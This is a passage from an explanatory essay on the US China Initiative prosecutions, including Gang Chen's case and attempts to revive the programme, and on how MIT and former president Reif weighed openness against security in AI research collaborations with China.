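Some people wanted MIT's leaders to be bolder from the start. APA Justice lists an open letter in Chinese, dated two days after the arrest, whose title urged them to raise their heads and straighten their spines. Reif had good reasons to be careful. He could not vouch for a professor's tax return, and MIT was itself answering prosecutors' requests for information. NBC Boston reported Lelling as saying that MIT had cooperated with them. If Reif had declared Chen innocent and been proved wrong, he would have weakened any later defence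 of Chinese researchers at MIT.

That reasoning applies to Chen's guilt or innocence, but not to the question the faculty raised. Reif could have said, without judging the evidence, that reviewing grants and recommending students were ordinary parts of a professor's job. He defended international collaboration in general terms and left that more pointed argument to his colleagues. Although the financial support was generous, Reif was cautious in public. He did not publicly ask the government to drop the charges, and he did not name the China Initiative in any of his three messages.

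By 2025 at the latest, Reif was criticising the China Initiative by name, in his *Foreign Affairs* essay on the brain drain. The Initiative had ended three years earlier, and he no longer spoke for MIT. He did not mention the Initiative in his opening remarks that July in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Brain Drain in Higher Education* (2025), although he spoke of Chinese-origin researchers returning to China.

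Chen was less restrained in a *Boston Globe* essay published the day after the dismissal, describing 371 days of "living hell" and what seemed to him "a politically and racially motivated prosecution". He told the *New York Times* that he no longer felt safe applying for federal grants. He said he had often talked colleagues out of taking their research abroad, but was no longer sure he would give the same advice.

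### The Initiative's record in court

Chen's was one of several cases against academics that collapsed. In September 2021 a judge acquitted Hu, the Tennessee professor, of concealing a minor affiliation with a Chinese university to get round a restriction on NASA funding. The judge found no evidence that Hu intended to deceive the government. Prosecutors had already dropped their case against Wang, whose lawyer said he had disclosed the affiliation they accused him of hiding from the NIH. They also dropped charges against five Chinese nationals accused of concealing military ties on visa applications, because the five had already spent longer in detention than their likely sentences.

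The government did win its case against Lieber in December 2021, when a jury took less than three hours to convict him of lying about his part in China's Thousand Talents programme and failing to report income from it. Thomas calls this the only conviction of an academic at trial up to then, though others had pleaded guilty. Simon Ang, formerly of the University of Arkansas, admitted lying to investigators about Chinese patents that listed him as an inventor, and prosecutors dropped the fraud charges in exchange. Lieber and Ang had lied about real ties, so the China Initiative did uncover dishonesty. But the dismissals and the acquittal are hard to reconcile with Rowe's finding that almost all the professors charged were convicted of some crime.

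The Justice Department never explained how it decided which cases belonged to the Initiative and never published full data on them, according to Chu and Hirono (2025), two Democratic members of Congress who led a letter against reviving it. Journalists at *MIT Technology Review*, a magazine the university owns, built their own database and found that 88% of the people charged were of Chinese heritage, according to The Tech's *Grant fraud case against mechanical engineering professor Gang Chen dismissed* (2022). That figure does not prove bias by itself, since people with family and professional ties to China would be overrepresented in any programme aimed at Chinese espionage. Testing for bias would require comparing the researchers who were charged with others who left similar foreign ties off their forms but were not, and the database covers only people who were charged.

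Criminal cases were also only a small part of the crackdown. Thomas reports that by the end of 2021, nearly 100 researchers had resigned or lost their jobs because of NIH investigations. Inquiries at the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of non-medical science, had led to 24 grants being suspended and 16 terminated. Administrative penalties are a more fitting response to an omission on a form than the threat of prison, but they rarely give the accused a public hearing like the one that cleared Hu. A senior administrator at Berkeley told Congress that one researcher, whom he believed innocent, had agreed to stop applying for grants for a time to avoid displeasing the agency.

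### Closure in February 2022

In December 2021, while Chen still faced trial, even Lelling wrote that the Initiative had "drifted and, in some significant ways, lost its focus".

The Justice Department ended the programme on 23 February 2022, after a review by Matthew Olsen, the head of its National Security Division. Olsen said that grouping cases under the Initiative's name had "helped give rise to a harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China, or viewed people with ties to China differently. He did not concede that prosecutors had acted with bias. The perception he described was close to what Reif had reported from MIT in 2019.

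The department replaced the Initiative with a strategy covering threats from several hostile states. The National Security Division would work with investigators to assess whether each case had evidence of intent and materiality and a real connection to national or economic security. Hu's prosecution had failed on intent and Chen's on materiality. The department could still pursue Chinese espionage and prosecute researchers for lying.

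### Attempts to bring it back

Republicans in Congress have tried to revive the China Initiative in two ways. The first is through the reports that accompany spending bills, which tell departments how to use their money. In September 2025, the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 for a package whose report directed the Justice Department to restore the Initiative's policies, according to *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* (Samson, 2026). In the report, the committee called the Initiative's closure "deeply irresponsible". It noted that 80% of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and that about 60% of trade secret cases had some connection to China.

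Those figures are a reasonable argument for investigating Chinese theft of trade secrets, but not for prosecuting professors over grant forms, which was the target of most of the criticism. Congress had rejected similar language in each of the two previous years and did so again in January 2026, as the Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026) reported. Chen called the decision "an important step, but it is not the end".

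The second route is a separate law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2026), which would create a "CCP Initiative" in the Justice Department for six years, named after the Chinese Communist Party. The initiative's resources would be separate from those for work on other hostile states, except in exceptional circumstances. One of its aims repeats, almost word for word, the 2018 goal of an enforcement strategy against "nontraditional collectors" in laboratories and universities.

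The bill limits that term to people who collect sensitive technology or information for a foreign government, so on a strict reading it would not cover a professor who left an appointment off a form. But prosecutors pursued such omissions under the 2018 goals, and the bill has no safeguard against their doing so again. The bill would require annual reports to Congress on resources, coordination and Chinese espionage, but not on how many academics prosecutors charged or how many cases failed.

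The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill 14 to 9 in March 2026, and in June it went on the calendar for a vote of the full House. It was still there in late August, according to Modern Action, a site that tracks legislation. It will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

However, prosecutors do not need a new law to investigate researchers. In June 2026 Fisher, Chen's former lawyer, said the country was "clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He described a "large uptick" in federal and state investigations of researchers linked to China, with agents searching homes and stopping people at the border (Seth, 2026, *China Initiative 2.0*). Fisher gave no totals, and a defence lawyer known for the Chen case will naturally hear from more people under investigation than most lawyers. He said most of the investigations had not led to charges, so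 courts have had little chance to test the evidence behind them.

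## Openness and security in AI research, 2019 to 2026

In February 2019, four months before his letter on immigration, Reif published *Prepare students for a future of artificial intelligence* in the *Financial Times* (Reif, 2019). He predicted that AI would help people learn more, waste less and live longer, but he also listed its risks as "threats to privacy, public safety, jobs and the security of nations". China was reportedly spending about $1 billion a year on AI. Reif wanted the US government to commit to at least a decade of coordinated investment in young researchers, computing time and university research centres.

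Reif also wanted universities to make their students "AI bilingual". Students of every subject would learn to use AI in their own work, and technologists would learn the ethics that should govern it. About 40% of MIT's students were already majoring in computer science, alone or with another subject, and the university was setting up a $1 billion college of computing. Reif proposed no limits on who could do AI research or what they could publish. He wrote that this was "no time to be afraid" and expected the countries that invested early to shape the technology for everyone else.

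### MIT's review of projects with China

MIT introduced its elevated-risk review the same year. A professor who wants a formal partnership in China, Russia or Saudi Arabia must pass this review in addition to MIT's usual checks on every international project. Reviewers consider national security, economic security, and civil and human rights.

According to Lester, Tsai and colleagues (2023), faculty and administrative committees examine the proposal with the professor who would lead it, and take advice from MIT's Washington office and from experts on the country. The hardest cases go to the Senior Risk Group, three senior administrators who usually have incomplete information and rely on judgement rather than precedent or standard rules. MIT can turn down a project even if it is legal. It has rejected some proposals, approved many and attached conditions to others, in some cases to make sure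 that the Chinese side gave as well as received. Lester and colleagues give no numbers, so an outsider cannot tell how strict the review is.

Reviewers always ask "What are the risks of not undertaking this collaboration?" A committee that looks only for dangers will find some in almost any project with China, and it is unlikely to take the blame for research that never happened. Asking the question makes the committee also consider the harm of refusing. One such harm is ignorance of what Chinese laboratories can do, since Lester and colleagues thought the United States was worse at assessing Chinese science than China was at assessing American science.

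The review has one large gap because it covers only formal agreements. Two scientists who share data and write a paper together need no approval if no contract or money is involved. Lester and colleagues defended this limit on grounds of academic freedom. They encouraged researchers to consult MIT's compliance staff about informal work with China but did not require it.

### Forbidden partners and nationality tests

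Reif commissioned "University Engagement with China: An MIT Approach" early in 2021, around the time of Gang Chen's arrest. Its eight authors included Daniela Rus, director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The paper appeared in November 2022, the month before Reif left office.

The strategy rules out joint research with China's national defence universities, its military research institutes and the defence laboratories inside its civilian universities. It also disqualifies any company that directly takes part in government intelligence work, supplies the Chinese armed forces with products for military use, or, on credible evidence, contributes to the suppression of human rights in Xinjiang or elsewhere in China. Under the strategy, MIT should not appoint postdocs or visiting researchers currently employed by Chinese military or security institutions.

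MIT staff and students commented on a draft. One pointed out that Ford, General Electric, Amazon and Microsoft all sell to the American military, and asked whether MIT would have to refuse their Chinese equivalents. This person wanted MIT to consider instead whether the joint work itself would help a military programme. Another thought the draft understated the danger in AI and computer science, and found it inconceivable that any Chinese AI company was not helping the government violate its citizens' rights. The authors did not list forbidden technologies, so reviewers had to settle such disagreements case by case.

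Lester and colleagues wanted fewer restrictions on people already in the United States. They urged the federal agencies to stop what some were doing, which was requiring universities to use nationality to decide who could work on a project. The government could vet people before admitting them, but after that, they argued, anyone should be free to join any unclassified project unless export controls forbade it. This is close to NSDD 189, Reagan's 1985 directive.

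The best argument against them is China's national intelligence law, which requires citizens to cooperate with the security services wherever they are. Lester and colleagues accepted that a student worried about family at home might comply. They proposed regulating conduct, saying that each research group should have written rules about sharing information and that MIT should discipline anyone who reports on colleagues to a foreign intelligence service. This spares the many students who do nothing wrong, but it deters leaks only if someone is likely to notice them.

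The authors were less consistent about a person's university than about nationality. In 2022 they exempted current graduate students of the defence universities from the ban on appointments, but a draft of their 2023 article for *Science* says MIT should not train graduates of those universities at all.

### SenseTime

MIT's alliance with SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, predates all these rules. SenseTime was founded by an MIT graduate, Xiao'ou Tang, and in February 2018 it became the first company to join a new MIT programme on human and machine intelligence. *MIT and SenseTime announce effort to advance artificial intelligence research*, published by MIT News at the time, said that the company's products included face recognition and video analysis, and that security was one of its markets. The projects SenseTime paid for were more varied, and included designing vaccines for skin cancer,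 measuring the robustness of neural networks and making agricultural markets fairer, according to MIT News.

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put SenseTime on its Entity List, which stops American companies from selling to it without permission. The department said that SenseTime and the 27 other organisations it listed had taken part in China's "campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" in Xinjiang, Fortune (2019) reported. MIT told Bloomberg News (2019) that it would review its ties with every organisation on the list and change them as necessary. The list included iFlytek, a voice-recognition company that also had a research partnership with MIT, according to the Associated Press (2019).

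The Washington Times (2020) reported that MIT had cut its ties with iFlytek by April 2020. MIT's decision about SenseTime is less clear. The College Fix, a campus news site, has reported that MIT kept the company's donation.

The case supports judging the partner as well as the research. None of the projects named above concerned surveillance, so a reviewer who looked only at the science, as the first commenter wanted, would probably have approved them. SenseTime would fail the 2022 strategy's human rights test if reviewers accepted the Commerce Department's evidence, and the strategy applies the same test to donors as to research sponsors. But MIT reviewed SenseTime only after the government had acted, although the company's work on face recognition and security had been public from the start.

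### Reif's case for academic ties

After he left the presidency, Reif gave his own reasons for working with China in a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, "American Universities Shouldn't Cut All Ties With China". *Universities as tools of diplomacy* (Reif, 2024) restates its argument that universities should manage their dealings with China carefully, but that security concerns should not lead to rules so broad that most exchanges become impossible.

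Reif had four reasons for keeping American research open to Chinese students and scientists. America gains talented students, most of whom stay. American scientists write more papers with Chinese scientists than with those of any other foreign country, so cutting them off would slow American research. The two countries need to work together on problems such as pandemics and climate change, where he thought the risks of cooperation were small. And when people in rival countries stop talking, an accident such as a collision between military aircraft is more likely to lead to war.

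Reif's fourth reason is historical. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1958 to exchange scientists, and in 1977 a National Academy of Sciences panel called the programme a "striking, even spectacular" success. It had connected the two countries' scientists, improved relations and shown the Americans what Soviet science could do. However, the Academy ran the programme it was assessing. Reif also pointed to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, whose negotiators included an MIT professor on the American side and an MIT graduate on the Iranian side. He said their shared experience helped, but its effect is hard to separate from the pressures that led both governments to negotiate.

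Reif wanted universities to match their scrutiny to the risk of each project and to go beyond what the law required. Even where the United States and China were "ferociously competitive", he thought they could do fundamental research together, publish it openly and compete over how to use it. He did not apply this approach to any particular kind of AI research. It is harder to apply in AI than in most of science, because a published method for tracking moving objects can be used by a biologist or a police force with little extra work.

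### Talks about guardrails

In July 2025 Kenneth Oye, an MIT political scientist, asked Reif at a Council on Foreign Relations webinar what could be done about interests that America and China share. Reif proposed that academics from both countries discuss how to use AI and gene editing safely and with what "guardrails". He particularly worried that such technologies might reach terrorists or other groups outside any government's control. He compared the idea to the ping-pong diplomacy of the Nixon years and hoped that trust built this way would later help with Taiwan and the South China Sea. He said he had been pushing for such talks "not with much success", though some were under way.

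The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) drew contributors from Tsinghua and Fudan universities, the Shanghai AI Lab, ByteDance, Huawei, Meta and Microsoft. Company researchers matter in such a group because academics can recommend guardrails for a commercial model but cannot install them.

Chinese participants also have limited influence at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank whose board included Reif, studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, a natural counterpart for the talks he wanted. It concluded that Beijing probably supported the association mainly to take part in global discussions, and that Chinese leaders' immediate priority was economic growth. It still saw the association as a victory for Chinese experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Reif's proposal would give those experts foreign allies, which would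 be useful even if the talks produced no binding commitments.

### Are chip export controls futile?

Reif was much more sceptical about using export controls to slow Chinese AI. In his 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay, he grouped limits on selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment with tariffs and investment curbs, and called the whole approach "ultimately futile". His evidence was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released a high-quality model that January without the enormous number of advanced chips people thought it would need. He expected China to invent its way around any obstacle "sooner or later".

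In 2018 Reif had argued only that defensive measures could not keep America ahead by themselves. His new claim was stronger, and DeepSeek's success does not establish it. DeepSeek showed that a developer could build a good model with fewer chips, but it used chips from Nvidia, an American company. An efficient developer can also do more with extra chips, so a shortage still limits what it can do.

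Reif's later remarks suggest that the shortage was real. In April 2026 he wrote that China had not managed to manufacture leading-edge chips for training the most advanced AI. That month, in NPR's *Former MIT president says the US is losing the innovation race* (2026), he said that American companies design such chips and TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using American and Japanese equipment and a critical machine from the Netherlands. He called this "a formula we have to maintain". The export controls depend on the same supply chain, since they work only because so few companies outside China can make the equipment. Reif did not explain how this fits with his calling the controls "futile". He may have meant that they would delay China but never stop it, but a delay can be useful, and "futile" would then be the wrong word.

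By December 2026 the strongest public models were still American. The best models that anyone could download were Chinese, and they were some months behind. Reif was right that the controls would not keep China out of advanced AI, but China had not overtaken America either. Part of the gap may come from American advantages other than the controls, such as access to capital.

The US government also changed its export controls, which makes them harder to judge. DGA Group's *AI Decrypted* (2026), a consultancy report, describes partial rollbacks after China restricted its exports of rare earths. Reif noted that the US government had demanded a share of Nvidia's and AMD's Chinese sales in return for licences to export more advanced AI chips. Some of China's recent progress may therefore have relied on American chips. If so, it would be weak evidence of whether China can do without them.

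### Joint papers with state-backed laboratories

The sharpest criticism of academic openness in AI came in December 2025 from Strategy Risks, a firm that sells intelligence on China, and the Human Rights Foundation, which paid for the research. *Shared Labs, Shared Harm* examined two state-backed Chinese institutions, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). Their researchers had written about 3,000 papers with overseas colleagues since 2020, according to the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025).

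The institutions have troubling ties to China's police and military. SAIRI's director since 2020 came from China Electronics Technology Group, the state company that built the AI policing system used for mass detention in Xinjiang. SAIRI works with the Ministry of Public Security and with MIT's former partners SenseTime and iFlytek. Zhejiang Lab has at least $1.25 billion from its provincial government and works with six institutes of the Chinese military. American agencies nevertheless paid for some of the joint research. SAIRI's papers acknowledge the National Science Foundation 13 times, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, partly funded a 2022 MIT collaboration on optical phase-shifting, which has uses in reconnaissance and biometric monitoring.

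Strategy Risks argued that the Chinese laboratories escaped checks because they rarely received grants directly and benefited through co-authorship instead. MIT's elevated-risk review has the same weakness, since it exempts informal collaboration. The foundation called for mandatory human rights checks and full disclosure of foreign partnerships. Disclosure would be easier to reconcile with academic freedom, because researchers could still choose whom to work with.

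The evidence that these collaborations caused harm is weaker than the evidence that they took place. One of the MIT examples is AlphaTracker, software that the foundation says could continuously monitor individuals in crowds. The Spectator's *The battle to stop US universities aiding Chinese repression* (2025), an article sympathetic to the critics, describes it as a tool for analysing animal behaviour that might also work on people. The foundation does not identify a surveillance system that Chinese police built with the results of a joint paper. Where researchers published their methods, the Chinese laboratories could have read them without being co-authors. Working together can still pass on practical skills that a paper leaves out, and some people will object to helping such an institution, whatever it learns.

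In *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration*, Wagner and Simon (2026) defend open science and object more broadly to this kind of reasoning. They say that critics treat co-authorship as a transfer of capability and an institutional affiliation as proof of bad intent. They also say that officials warn scientists about China but never tell them which work is safe.

Their remedy is to sort research fields into three groups by the kind of harm they could cause, its likelihood and its severity. Green fields, such as pure mathematics and climate science, would be fully open. Yellow fields would stay unclassified, but researchers would have to register their projects and might be limited to working with allies. Red fields would be classified or open only to Americans. A field would be red if two of the three measures were high, or if the possible consequences were catastrophic.

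This helps Reif less with AI than with other subjects. Wagner and Simon take their red category largely from government lists of critical technologies, and AI is on both the White House's 2024 list and the Pentagon's 2025 list. Applied strictly, their scheme would end most joint AI research with China, including fundamental work that Reif would allow. But they want America to work with China in yellow fields where China leads, and they leave specialists to classify the subfields, so research on AI safety might be classified differently from research on tracking people. Reif would judge each project separately, which avoids classifying a whole field but requires every university to have MIT's expertise.

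Congress has considered a much blunter rule, the SAFE Research Act, which would essentially deny federal funding to researchers with links to China or other countries deemed hostile. The Spectator reported that the House passed it in 2025. More than 700 academics signed a letter defending international collaboration. Steven Kivelson, the Stanford physicist who organised the letter, said his work on quantum matter was so far from any military use that secrecy would be "sort of ludicrous". That is a good argument for openness in quantum physics, but many AI researchers could not make it about their own work.

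### Research inside companies

Reif argues for openness in research that scientists intend to publish. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he distinguished it from company research, which he said serves the products a company plans to sell. But companies now build the strongest AI models, and the leading American companies keep secret their methods and their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In these essays and interviews, Reif does not discuss how such companies should protect their models or which employees should have access to them.

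Some of Reif's views apply easily to AI. In 2018 he supported strong action against the theft of intellectual property, and a thief who copied a model's weights would get the finished product at once. His objection to suspecting people because of their ancestry also applies to AI companies, since they can limit access by job and monitor everyone for unusual copying.

Under the MIT strategy, anyone the government admits to the country may join any unclassified project. This rule suits a campus where the results will soon be public, but it works less well for AI companies. A company that keeps its model weights secret is more like Lincoln Laboratory, which limits the role of foreign researchers. Applying those limits to AI companies would exclude many of the people Reif wants America to attract.
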